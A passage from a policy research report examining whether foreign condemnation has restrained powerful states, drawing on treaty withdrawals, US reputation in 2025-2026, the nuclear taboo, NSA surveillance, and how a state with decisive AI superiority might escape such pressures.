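Outsiders did not change their behavior, although every withdrawal was public. Schmidt concludes that governments react when a commitment made to them is broken, and that a general reputation for unreliability cannot explain the pattern. Guzman's theory could still be correct, because almost all the departing states followed the treaty's own rules for leaving. They broke no promise, so outsiders had no obvious reason to trust them less.

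The effect was larger when the departing state was a major power, probably because more people noticed. This is rare evidence of a penalty that grows with a state's power. But a great power could easily do without 29 ratifications spread over seven years. The count also gives a minor technical convention the same weight as an arms treaty.

The effect also depended on the treaty's subject. When a state left an economic or security agreement, the other members also cooperated less with it on human rights and the environment. Leaving a human rights or environmental treaty reduced economic and security cooperation much less, and some of that decline seems to have begun before the withdrawal. A government that abandons a human rights treaty therefore risks little of the economic and security cooperation it probably values most.

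Schmidt looked more closely at France. In 1966 President de Gaulle withdrew the country from the agreement governing allied troops on its soil and told the United States to remove its soldiers. Lyndon Johnson ordered his officials not to retaliate, but some of them, along with West German officials, still sought harsher terms from France in the talks that followed. The Soviet ambassador, by contrast, said his country would be happy to sign a treaty with France. NATO members joined fewer treaties with France until 1970, the year de Gaulle died, and cooperation was back to normal by 1972. The quick recovery may be unusual, because Schmidt found that a change of leader generally made little difference.

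### The fall of 2025 and 2026

American popularity has since fallen faster than in any of the years Schmidt studied. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the Pew Research Center's annual surveys in 20 countries. The figures below are medians.

| Year | Favorable view of the US | Favorable view of China | Confidence in the US president | Confidence in Xi Jinping |
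|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 58% | 32% | 54% | 19% |
| 2024 | 54% | 33% | 47% | 19% |
| 2025 | 48% | 38% | 32% | 25% |
| 2026 | 36% | 46% | 21% | 31% |

The United States was less popular in Britain, France, Germany, Mexico, Indonesia and South Korea in 2026 than in 2008, five years into the Iraq war. Schulman's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026) also reports that fewer people now consider it a reliable partner, which is closer to what Guzman means by reputation. In Sweden, the share who consider it reliable fell from 83% in 2022 to 31%.

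Several American actions could explain the fall between 2025 and 2026. Donald Trump announced tariffs on nearly every trading partner in April 2025, as Pew was finishing that year's interviews. On January 7, 2026, he ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies. At the end of February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Pew's 2026 interviews ran from February 8 to May 13, so some people answered before the war began and most of the others answered afterward.

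The war can't have caused the whole change, because Gallup found a similar reversal before it started. *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability. What Happened?* (Huang, 2026) reports Gallup's 2025 ratings of the two countries' leadership from more than 130 countries. Median approval was 36% for China and 31% for the United States. Approval minus disapproval was −1 for China and −15 for the United States, the lowest US score on record. Huang attributes some of the reversal to China's electric cars, video games and diplomacy, but most of it to the United States losing approval.

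The order to leave 66 bodies probably changed opinion less than you would expect from the number. It covered 31 UN entities and 35 others, and Romero and Patrick note that many were small, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. The most important included the UN's climate convention and UN Women. The United States stayed in the UN itself, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

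Withdrawal can also weaken domestic pressure to cooperate. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026) describes a survey of the same Americans before and after Trump announced he was leaving the Paris climate agreement. Support for the agreement fell by 9.3 points among Republicans, while in Argentina news of the withdrawal barely affected support. Leaving seems to persuade a president's own voters more than it persuades foreigners.

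### Did the United States want what it lost?

In June 2025 Keohane and Nye warned in *Foreign Affairs* that Trump was relying too much on coercion, undermining allies' trust and withdrawing from institutions that gave American power legitimacy. They thought this could help China but did not claim the damage was already permanent. Slaughter wrote in February 2026 that their predictions seemed to be coming true, and then asked whether it mattered.

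She argued that losing soft power makes coalitions harder to build, so the loss restrains only governments that want coalitions. Earlier presidents wanted allies to help oppose Russia and China, vote with the United States at the UN and support democracy abroad. Trump's National Security Strategy has other priorities, including reducing migration to the United States, keeping rival powers out of the Western Hemisphere and dominating new technologies.

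Trump has also won substantial concessions through pressure. In June 2025, NATO's members promised to raise defense and related spending to 5% of national income by 2035. The next month, the European Union accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports to the United States without retaliating. The UN, to which Washington owed about $4 billion by spring 2026, cut its regular budget by 15% and eliminated nearly 3,000 headquarters posts. Romero and Patrick expect some of the savings to do harm because such abrupt cuts leave little time to separate useful work from waste, but the cuts are roughly what the administration had asked for.

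Slaughter's article appeared less than three weeks before the attack on Iran. Trump then wanted bases, airspace and warships from the same allies whose opinion had seemed unimportant. A government may therefore learn how much it needs other countries' cooperation only after it has damaged its relations with them.

### Bases and warships for the war with Iran

Spain refused to let the United States use the bases at Rota and Morón for strikes on Iran. According to Brussels Signal's *Spain insists on refusing US use of bases for Iran strikes* (2026), the foreign minister argued the agreement governing the bases did not cover the offensive. Trump threatened to end all trade with Spain, though 1News (2026) noted that it was unclear how he could, because the EU negotiates trade for all its members. Trump also said American forces could fly in and use the bases if they wanted to. The US instead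 moved 15 aircraft out, according to Reuters' *Trump says US will cut all trade with Spain* (2026). Spain later closed its airspace to planes involved in the war.

Other allies refused specific requests. Britain did not let American bombers use its bases for the opening attack. France did not let Israel fly American weapons over its territory, according to a Western diplomat and two other people who spoke to Reuters (2026). Italy turned away aircraft bound for the Middle East. The newspaper that broke the story, as cited by L'Orient Today, said this was because the Americans had not asked for clearance or consulted Italian commanders.

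These refusals did not stop the war, because the United States had alternatives. Many of the tanker aircraft that left Spain went to Germany and France, according to Mexico Business News' *US Threatens Trade With Spain; Any Break Targets the EU*. Britain soon allowed what it called defensive missions against Iranian missile launchers, and Hvylya describes American B-1 bombers loading at a base in England. AviationPros' *Europe Hardens Stance Against Trump’s Iran War in Threat to NATO* (2026) found that the offensive relied heavily on European bases, ports and airspace even as the refusals accumulated.

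Public opinion does not reliably predict which governments refused. Similar shares of Spaniards (30%) and Germans (27%) had a favorable view of the United States in Pew's survey. Yet in early March Spain's was the only major European government openly criticizing the strikes, according to RANE (2026). Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, sat beside Trump while Trump threatened Spain, and Chatham House's *Sánchez’s principled stand against Trump matters. So does Merz’s silence* (2026) criticized Merz for not defending a fellow European government. Spain had a left-wing government and Germany a conservative one, and Germany depends more on American troops for its defense.

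The United States found it harder to get other countries to send warships. In March, Trump asked allies and China to help escort ships through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, but most declined or did not commit. In April, Britain and France offered to lead a peaceful mission, but only after a lasting truce. In early August, more than 30 countries were still discussing plans, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *‘De-escalation’: Europe hesitates as US pushes for Hormuz naval mission* (2026), and disruption in the strait was straining the world economy.

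This looks more like opposition to one war than a refusal to deal with Washington. Analysts mostly attributed the delay to Europe's fear of being drawn into the fighting and a lack of support from Gulf states. Britain avoided criticizing the attack and said it shared the American aim of reopening the strait. But ynet's *Europe resists US push for Hormuz patrol without a stable Iran ceasefire* (2026) also mentions resentment that Washington had not consulted Europeans before the war. Schmidt's theory would predict that this resentment will outlast the quarrel over Iran because it comes from direct experience, though it is too early to check.

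Trump responded by making American protection less certain. Axios' *NATO slides into Trump-induced coma* (2026) summarizes his position as a warning that allies who would not help in his war might not get American help in their own wars. Such a threat may make frightened countries more obedient for a while, but it also gives them a reason to depend less on the United States.

### Trade, weapons and travel

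Some American allies have begun to reduce that dependence. In December 2025 Canada gained access to a €150 billion EU loan program for buying weapons. A month later it agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff, in return for lower Chinese tariffs on Canadian canola. In January 2026 the EU signed a trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American bloc, and completed negotiations on another with India.

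It is hard to say how much of this resulted from American conduct. The EU first opened talks with Mercosur in 1999 and with India in 2007. American tariffs probably helped to finish both agreements by making other markets more valuable, and they would have had that effect even if Europeans had still admired the United States.

Weapons purchases show how slowly a state's dependence on another changes. Trump wanted to acquire Greenland, a Danish territory, and in September 2025 Denmark chose a French-Italian air defense system over the American Patriot. But the next month it announced plans to buy 16 more American F-35 fighters. Denmark already flew F-35s, and a second type of fighter would have meant new training, new spare parts and years of delay.

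Ordinary customers can change their minds faster. Canadians made 37% fewer return trips by car from the United States in July 2025 than a year earlier, according to Statistics Canada. Visits to the United States from outside North America fell by only a few percent over the year. American exports of spirits to Canada fell by 85% in the second quarter of 2025, according to the Distilled Spirits Council, an industry group. Governments caused most of that drop, not individual shoppers, because provincial liquor monopolies had taken American bottles off their shelves in response to the tariffs.

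Even the Canadian boycott is small relative to the American economy. Canadians spent roughly $20 billion on visits to the United States in 2024. Cutting that by a quarter would lose Americans about $5 billion, or less than 0.02% of national income. Hotels near the border would suffer, and their owners might complain to Congress, but the loss would give a president little reason to change a policy he cared about.

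### Anger at abuse, or fear for themselves?

The Canadian reaction also raises doubts about what foreigners were punishing. Trump had imposed tariffs on Canada and talked of making it the 51st American state. Canadians would have had reason to resent this even if the United States had treated its prisoners and migrants well.

Pew's survey offers a way to separate the two motives, because it included a question on whether each government respects the personal freedoms of its own people. In Canada, 34% said that the American government does and 13% said that the Chinese government does, yet 44% had a favorable view of China and only 33% of the United States. At least 31% of Canadians must therefore like China without believing that it respects its people's freedoms. Their opinion of a country evidently depends heavily on something other than those freedoms. China's popularity has also risen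 while its repression in Xinjiang continues.

Foreigners did notice American abuses. The share of Canadians who think the US government respects personal freedoms fell from 60% in 2021 to 34% in 2026, and the share of Swedes fell from 61% to 27%. But people angry about tariffs may also rate a country lower on everything else, so the trade dispute could explain part of this fall.

A late-2025 poll that Slaughter discusses offers similar evidence. Across ten European countries, an average of 16% still saw the United States as an ally, while 20% saw it as a rival or an enemy. Opinion in countries such as India, Brazil and South Africa had changed much less. Slaughter suspects that people there had never believed the United States lived up to its values, which would fit Finnemore's argument about hypocrisy. But Europeans also had more to lose, because they depended on an American promise of defense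 that now looked doubtful.

Fear of China improves opinion of the United States in countries where China is the nearer threat. In Japan, 50% had a favorable view of the United States and 11% of China, and the United States was also more popular than China in India, South Korea and the Philippines. Japan had faced American tariffs too, but it still needed American protection.

European governments resisted the United States most firmly when it threatened European countries. In January 2026 Trump threatened new tariffs on eight European countries that had supported Denmark over Greenland. The European Parliament suspended work on the EU's trade deal with the United States, stock prices fell, and Trump dropped the threat within a week. European governments had also objected to the American sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court, but none of them put a trade deal at risk in response.

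## Has stigma restrained states with a decisive technological lead?

The United States has twice held a technical advantage that no other country could match. It alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and for several years afterward the Soviet Union could do little to strike back at it. By 2013 it could intercept foreigners' communications on a scale that no ally could equal, partly because much of the world's internet traffic crossed American networks. Other governments and campaigners condemned the bomb and the surveillance, and the United States accepted limits on both. It is harder to tell how many of those limits the condemnation caused.

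### The bomb in Korea

American forces came close to defeat in Korea in late 1950, after China entered the war, and then fought to a stalemate, but they never used nuclear weapons. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, attributes this partly to an emerging taboo, a shared belief that nobody should use nuclear weapons first. She does not claim that the taboo explains most cases of restraint. The taboo did not exist in 1945, when few American officials had doubts about bombing Hiroshima.

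In November 1950 a State Department official warned that even if an atomic attack achieved no more than ordinary bombing, "the effect on world opinion will be vastly different." Later that month President Truman gave reporters the impression that he was considering an atomic attack. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. Officials in poorer countries reportedly suspected that the United States would use atomic weapons on Asians but not on Europeans.

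The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the top US military officers, had other reasons for caution. They thought the United States had too few bombs to spare any from the defense of Europe, and they saw few good targets in Korea. They also feared that an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Tannenwald replies that the stigma may have shaped these military judgments. Officers who opposed using the bomb tended to say there were no good targets, while those who favored it found plenty. But the influence could also have run the other way, since people may more easily object on moral grounds to a weapon they already think is useless.

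Better evidence comes from 1953, when Dwight Eisenhower was president and the United States was no longer short of atomic bombs. By Tannenwald's figures, the arsenal had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187. Eisenhower suspected that atomic weapons might even be cheaper than shelling the enemy's dugouts, according to State Department records. On March 31 he told his advisers that using them would be worthwhile if it brought a substantial victory. When a civilian consultant urged him to drop a couple, he replied that perhaps they should, but that the effect on allies, who expected to be the battleground in a nuclear war, would be very serious. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records that he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Dulles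 conceded that world opinion ruled out using the bomb for the time being.

These men were speaking in secret about a scruple they wanted to get rid of, so they had little reason to exaggerate it, as officials often do in public. Their words are strong evidence that they saw foreign opinion as an obstacle. The obstacle was not purely moral, because the allies Eisenhower had in mind were afraid of being bombed themselves.

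Military doubts persisted too. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* records that at a meeting that spring, General J. Lawton Collins, the Army's chief of staff, said recent tests had shown that well dug-in soldiers could survive close to an atomic explosion. The Communists were dug in along 150 miles of front, while the ports that supplied American troops would be ideal targets if the Soviet Union retaliated. Paul Nitze of the State Department said there was "no unshakeable policy barrier" to using the bomb. He listed trouble with allies as one disadvantage to weigh, and thought it would be worse if the weapons did not work well.

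In May 1953 Eisenhower's National Security Council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the Korean truce talks broke down. China accepted terms a few weeks later. The stigma against using atomic weapons may have delayed a decision long enough for the war to end, but it was never tested against a president who had decided to use them.

### A taboo the United States opposed

*Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) shows that the norm against using nuclear weapons developed against American wishes, although powerful states are often thought to create the norms that suit them. In January 1946 the first resolution of the UN General Assembly called for the elimination of atomic weapons, and in 1948 a UN commission classed them with poison gas and germ weapons as "weapons of mass destruction". Some 500 million people signed a 1950 petition to ban the bomb. Communists led the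 organization behind it, and American officials regarded Soviet proposals for a ban as propaganda. But a ban appealed to many people who had no loyalty to Moscow, so a rival's criticism can evidently hurt a state by persuading third parties. After the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, scientists, churches and pacifists built a mass movement against nuclear testing.

The Eisenhower administration tried to overcome this stigma. Dulles argued in speeches and articles that small nuclear weapons were much like any other weapons, and the government suppressed information about radiation. The campaign failed, and in May 1957 Dulles told the National Security Council that using nuclear weapons in local wars would cause the United States to "be cast as a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier." He still expected the world to accept such weapons eventually.

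The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 325th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) also shows why opinion abroad mattered. The United States relied on its allies for troops and access to their territory, and the State Department did not want to risk "erosion of alliance and base arrangements vital to our security." According to the draft policy before the council, American dependence on foreign bases would probably diminish in the long run. If officials held back partly because they needed those bases, better missiles and longer-range bombers would gradually remove that reason for restraint.

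The stigma did not stop the United States from building up its nuclear arsenal, which passed 18,000 weapons by 1960. In 1954 NATO adopted plans to use small nuclear weapons first if the Soviet army attacked. Protest probably had more effect on testing. In August 1958 Eisenhower remarked that world opinion was more powerful than the new bombs in obliging the United States to follow certain policies, and that year the United States joined the Soviet Union and Britain in suspending tests. A treaty banning tests in the atmosphere followed in 1963. But these limits applied to the Soviet Union too, and fallout was contaminating milk that American children drank, so the United States also had reasons of its own to accept them.

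### Vietnam

The United States had plenty of nuclear weapons and suitable targets during the Vietnam War, but it lost without using them. In October 1964 George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, wrote a memo on what a nuclear attack would involve, with more than a dozen paragraphs on the political damage (Tannenwald 2003, *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*). He predicted that using even one nuclear weapon would greatly increase the loss of American prestige in poorer and nonaligned countries, especially because the victims would again be Asian. He also thought using one would free the Soviet Union from the restraint world opinion had imposed on it.

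Secretary of State Dean Rusk heard similar objections in Asia, even from Chiang Kai-shek, the anti-Communist leader of Taiwan. Chiang had a practical motive, since China would probably have retaliated against his island. Rusk later said he had opposed using nuclear weapons mainly because they would kill civilians, but also because of fallout, political damage, a lack of good targets and the availability of other weapons. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said he had privately advised two presidents never to use nuclear weapons first. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, believed Rusk and McNamara would have resigned if President Johnson had decided to use the bomb in Vietnam.

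Much of this testimony comes from memoirs and interviews long after the war, when opposition to nuclear use had become respectable. McNamara sounded less certain in April 1965, when he told reporters, on condition of anonymity, that inhibitions about using nuclear weapons were not overwhelming. He may have been bluffing to frighten North Vietnam, and he publicly withdrew the threat within days.

Fear of a wider war is the main rival explanation. Johnson worried constantly that China or the Soviet Union would intervene, and Ball's memo warned of Soviet involvement. Tannenwald points out that the Joint Chiefs considered intervention unlikely, and that civilian leaders accepted other steps that risked war with China. Former president Eisenhower, whom Johnson consulted in February 1965, recommended using nuclear weapons if China entered the war and said that no "gentleman's agreement" should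 prevent their use. But a president can take some risks of a wider war and still refuse the step most likely to cause one. Foreign opinion, conscience and fear of escalation all weighed against using nuclear weapons, so the Vietnam case cannot show which would have been enough alone.

The taboo also did little to protect people whom the United States could kill by other means. Tannenwald cites an estimate that 3.6 million Vietnamese died in the war. She suggests that treating nuclear weapons as uniquely wicked may make other kinds of destruction seem more acceptable. In Korea, for instance, Truman refused to use an atomic bomb on a dam on the Yalu River, but American aircraft later bombed the river's power plants with conventional explosives.

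### Would American voters object?

Shortly after the Second World War, about 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan. Experiments suggest that many would still support a nuclear attack if it seemed useful. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria. When conventional and nuclear strikes each had a 90% chance of destroying the laboratory, about 19% preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%, just over half did. Those who objected to nuclear use seemed to do so mainly because they feared other countries would copy it.

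Sagan and Valentino later asked survey respondents about a hypothetical war with Iran in which the president could either invade, losing 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. About 56% preferred the bomb if it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and 48% still preferred it if it would kill 2 million. In both versions, nearly 60% said they would approve if the president dropped it.

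Later studies have found that such attitudes are easy to shift. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports experiments with variations of the Iran story, concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons and that much depends on the context and the person. Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* (2022) summarizes a 2021 experiment by Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells. Vivid information about the effects of an attack reduced support, and so did a risk of nuclear retaliation, which a leader with a nuclear monopoly would not face.

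Officials in the 1950s also assumed that foreigners would be more hostile to nuclear use than Americans were. Schwartz (2024) quotes NSC-68, an influential American policy paper of 1950, which predicted that a larger share of Western Europeans than Americans would doubt that a nuclear war was just. He tested this assumption with surveys in the United States and India that varied which country used the bomb. He reports in Lawfare that respondents were no less supportive of nuclear use by an ally or partner than by their own country. Between 37% and 54% supported nuclear use by a foreign country. The surveys did not cover Western Europe, and none of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons, but foreign opinion might be less of an obstacle to nuclear use today than it was for Dulles.

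These surveys do not refute Tannenwald, whose evidence is about what officials believed decades earlier. Respondents were also reading about an imaginary attack, not seeing burned children on television. But the surveys suggest that domestic pressure would be a weak restraint if using nuclear weapons promised to save American lives. Leaders might then have to resist their own public, which could be difficult. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues found in *Atomic Responsiveness* that policymakers were notably more willing to endorse a nuclear attack on a country without nuclear weapons when they learned that the public strongly supported it.

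### Spying on friends

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). They showed that the NSA was collecting foreigners' emails and other data from American companies such as Google and Facebook. A 2008 law, known as Section 702, let the NSA target non-Americans abroad without individual warrants.

Allied leaders protested loudest when they were targets themselves. President Dilma Rousseff of Brazil put off a state visit to Washington and denounced the spying at the United Nations. In October, Chancellor Angela Merkel of Germany called President Obama after learning that the NSA had apparently monitored her phone, and said that spying among friends was unacceptable. Germany and Brazil then sponsored a resolution on privacy, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote after the United States and its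 allies softened the wording.

Brazil may have imposed the clearest penalty for the NSA's spying. In December 2013 it chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's in a deal worth about $4.5 billion. A Brazilian official told Reuters that the spying had ruined the American bid, though the Swedish jets were also cheaper. Germany asked the United States for a mutual no-spying agreement and did not get one, but its intelligence service continued to work with the NSA. Trade talks between the United States and the European Union also began on schedule.

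Public opinion showed a similar split. In Pew's surveys, the share of Germans who thought the American government respected its own people's freedoms fell from 81% in 2013 to 58% in 2014. The share with a favorable view of the United States fell only from 53% to 51%.

### Why leaks hurt a state that preaches

Farrell and Finnemore argue that leaks weaken American soft power by exposing hypocrisy. In a passage reproduced in Hot Air's *The end of U.S. hypocrisy* (2013), they base this partly on institutions such as the World Bank and the UN, which have American commitments to law, democracy and free trade built into them. They add that most American politicians do not notice the gap between these commitments and their country's conduct, which has made their hypocrisy more convincing.

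Good Authority's *The U.S. is losing its hypocrisy advantage* calls the result an "accelerating hypocrisy collapse". Hundreds of thousands of Americans had access to secrets that would embarrass the country, so Washington could no longer count on hiding the difference between its ideals and its conduct. The 2013 essay, which Crooked Timber excerpts, suggested that Washington might eventually have to practice what it preached.

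A reply quoted in Crooked Timber's *More on US hypocrisy* says that the charge of American hypocrisy comes with little compelling evidence. American officials maintained that spying for national security is different from China's theft of commercial secrets. If so, the United States could condemn the theft and still spy for national security without contradicting itself. Tapping an ally's phone is harder to defend on those grounds, but European governments spied on allies too, and in 2015 Germans learned that their own service had helped the NSA spy on European targets.

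American conduct since then only partly supports the prediction that exposure would force reform. In a later essay, *Hypocrisy is a Useful Tool in Foreign Affairs*, Farrell and Finnemore argue that hypocrisy once helped presidents work with unsavory allies while professing high ideals, and that Donald Trump is too crude to use it.

### Embarrassment or market access?

Obama made his first concession in January 2014, seven months after Edward Snowden's leaks began. Presidential Policy Directive 28 limited the use of data collected in bulk to six purposes, such as countering terrorism and weapons proliferation. It also required agencies to extend to foreigners some of the rules that protected Americans' personal information from being kept or shared. Obama separately promised not to monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling national security reason. Foreigners could not enforce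 any of this in court, and bulk collection continued.

Embarrassment was probably much of the reason for the directive, since Europe's courts had not yet blocked any transfers of data to the United States. But American technology companies were already lobbying for reform because they feared losing customers. In November 2013 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had also given Washington 13 recommendations for saving Safe Harbor, the arrangement that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States.

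Europe's real leverage came from its courts. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, used the Snowden disclosures in a complaint about Facebook's transfers of his data. In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor, which more than 4,000 companies relied on. In 2020, in another Schrems case, it struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield. The court held that American surveillance was not limited to what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no independent body to hear their complaints.

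| Date | American concession | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Directive 28 protects some of foreigners' data | Seven months of leaks and allied protests |
| February 2016 | Congress lets citizens of approved countries sue over some misuse of their records | End of Safe Harbor, October 2015 |
| July 2016 | Privacy Shield adds an ombudsperson for Europeans' complaints | End of Safe Harbor, October 2015 |
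| October 2022 | Order limits surveillance and creates a review court | End of Privacy Shield, July 2020 |

The most detailed protections thus came nine years after the embarrassment, and after Europe had threatened the flow of data. President Biden's 2022 order requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, and it created the Data Protection Review Court, whose decisions bind the intelligence agencies. The White House said that data transfers supported an economic relationship with the EU worth $7.1 trillion a year. In May 2023, Irish regulators fined Facebook's owner €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, so the company had a large stake in the new arrangement. The EU approved transfers again that July.

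The order also gave more to people from countries with this kind of leverage. Its limits on surveillance apply to people of any nationality, but only people from countries that the attorney general has approved can complain to the new court. To qualify, a country must allow commercial data transfers to the United States. The first approvals covered the EU and three closely associated countries, and Britain soon followed. Brazil had protested as angrily as Germany in 2013, but Brazilians did not get the same right.

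Even for Europeans, the protection is modest. The court is part of the Justice Department rather than the judiciary. It tells complainants only that either it found no violation or the government has fixed one, without revealing whether anyone spied on them. Meanwhile, surveillance has expanded. The intelligence agencies report that the number of foreign targets under Section 702 rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 292,000 in 2024. Americans gained more from the same leaks, because Congress ended the bulk collection of their phone records in 2015.

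In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which helps check compliance with the 2022 order. That left the board with too few members to act. A French legislator, Philippe Latombe, was already challenging the EU's approval of data transfers. The EU's General Court ruled against him in September 2025, but it judged the arrangement as it stood in 2023, before the dismissals. He appealed to the Court of Justice, which had struck down both earlier agreements. The order and the EU's approval were still in force at the start of 2026.

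Any president could cancel the surveillance order with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's tighter rules on drone strikes. Unlike drone strikes in Yemen, ending the surveillance rules would cost American companies money, which may explain why the order has survived. But it may also have survived because it barely hinders the agencies.

### Two cases from one country

Foreign opinion affected how the United States used its advantage more than how large an advantage it acquired. The nuclear arsenal grew while officials worried about using it, and surveillance grew while they added safeguards. In both cases the United States also depended on the people it offended, since American bombers needed allied bases in the 1950s and American internet companies later needed European customers. Neither case shows what would have happened if it had needed nothing from them.

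Two cases from one democracy can show that stigma sometimes makes an advantage harder to use, but not how much harder or how often this is enough to restrain a state. The cases are also well known partly because the United States showed some restraint. Tannenwald also mentions that Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982 and that the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan.

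Stigma did not stop Italy from using gas in Ethiopia. Italy had ratified a treaty against gas warfare in 1928, but from December 1935 its aircraft attacked Ethiopians with mustard gas. Ethiopia could not retaliate in kind. It protested to the League of Nations, which had already imposed sanctions over the invasion but never extended them to oil. Italy won the war within months, and the League lifted the sanctions in July 1936. In the Second World War, the European powers could all have retaliated in kind, and they did not use gas on each other's armies in battle.

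## Which of these pressures would reach a state with decisive AI superiority?

The United States accepted some limits on its atomic bombs and its surveillance while it still needed foreign bases and customers. A state far enough ahead in AI might need neither. Decisive AI superiority means a lead that no other state or coalition could resist. The term adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined in 2014 as a set of advantages large enough for an actor "to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom's actor could be a company or an AI system, but in this report it is always a state.

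No state has decisive AI superiority. How past governments responded to condemnation is evidence of how such a state would respond, but those governments were weaker, so any claim about a dominant state is an inference.

### A lead of months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best AI models that companies offer as a service with the best "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index of AI progress. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026.

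Because the best closed models are American and the best open ones are Chinese, these figures are a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. The true gap could be larger or smaller, since laboratories may be keeping stronger models private. The indexes also measure only the quality of a model, and a country with more chips could run many more copies of an equally good one.

Nobody knows how long a lead must be to be decisive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The present gap is about three months. He gives no calculation, and the export controls he recommends would hold back his company's Chinese competitors. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, also expect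 AI to separate strong countries from weak ones, but perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts claim.

### How a lead could become decisive

The most detailed argument that one country could pull away peacefully is Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which its author calls speculative. Forethought is a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) defines as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. With AGI and capable robots, a country could turn its output into more labor, which would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger.

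Forethought illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. Take two isolated economies with starting outputs of 2 and 1, and let k be 0.01 per year. After 25 years their outputs are 4 and 1.33, so the larger economy is three times the size of the smaller one. After 40 years they are 10 and 1.67, a ratio of six. If both had grown at the same constant rate, the ratio would still be two.

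Because real countries trade, and the others could combine into a larger economy than the leader's, Forethought concludes that the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a comparable change would raise the American share to about 70%.

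The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreigners build things, and the new robots would end up abroad. Washington would have to block many of these sales, but the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) says the administration is seeking global dominance through technology exports. Exports could make other countries dependent on American AI, but by Forethought's reasoning they would also help those countries keep up.

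In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) modeled two competing economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. He ran the model with thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some runs the follower caught up, while in others a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. Dominance didn't require AI that improves itself, because profits from using AI could pay for more hardware, and experience with AI could improve the technology. But the model assumes that AI can replace human labor perfectly and that nobody misuses it or loses control of it.

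Other RAND researchers expect more obstacles. Ahmed and Chorev (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that leading powers will still depend on foreign resources and other players, which will make it hard to turn an AI advantage into geopolitical dominance. They also think the gap between great and middle powers may grow. RAND's *A New Age of Nations* (2026) presents Michael Mazarr's view that success with AI depends as much on people and governance as on technology. If he is right, a country could have the best models and still fail to dominate because its society handles the disruption from AI badly.

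### Penalties and chokepoints

Great powers have lost little trade, aid or investment because of condemnation. Decisive AI superiority would probably reduce these losses further, because a state that can replace foreign workers and suppliers loses less when foreigners refuse to deal with it.

Forethought gives an example in which the United States has over half of world output and suddenly stops trading, and every country's output falls by two thirds. That would be a catastrophe today. If the economy doubled every 30 years, roughly the historical pace, recovery would take about 48 years. If it doubled every year, recovery would take about 19 months. A boycott may therefore be a much weaker threat to a fast-growing economy, even if the immediate damage is just as large.

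Some suppliers would be hard to replace at first. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets for motors and weapons. Data centers also need a lot of electricity. The United States can produce most of its own energy but imports most of its large power transformers.

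China has used the threat of a shortage to win concessions from the United States. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earth exports, and President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. At the end of the month China suspended the new controls for a year. In return, the United States cut an existing tariff and suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. China's pressure constrained the United States in a trade negotiation and had nothing to do with American abuses.

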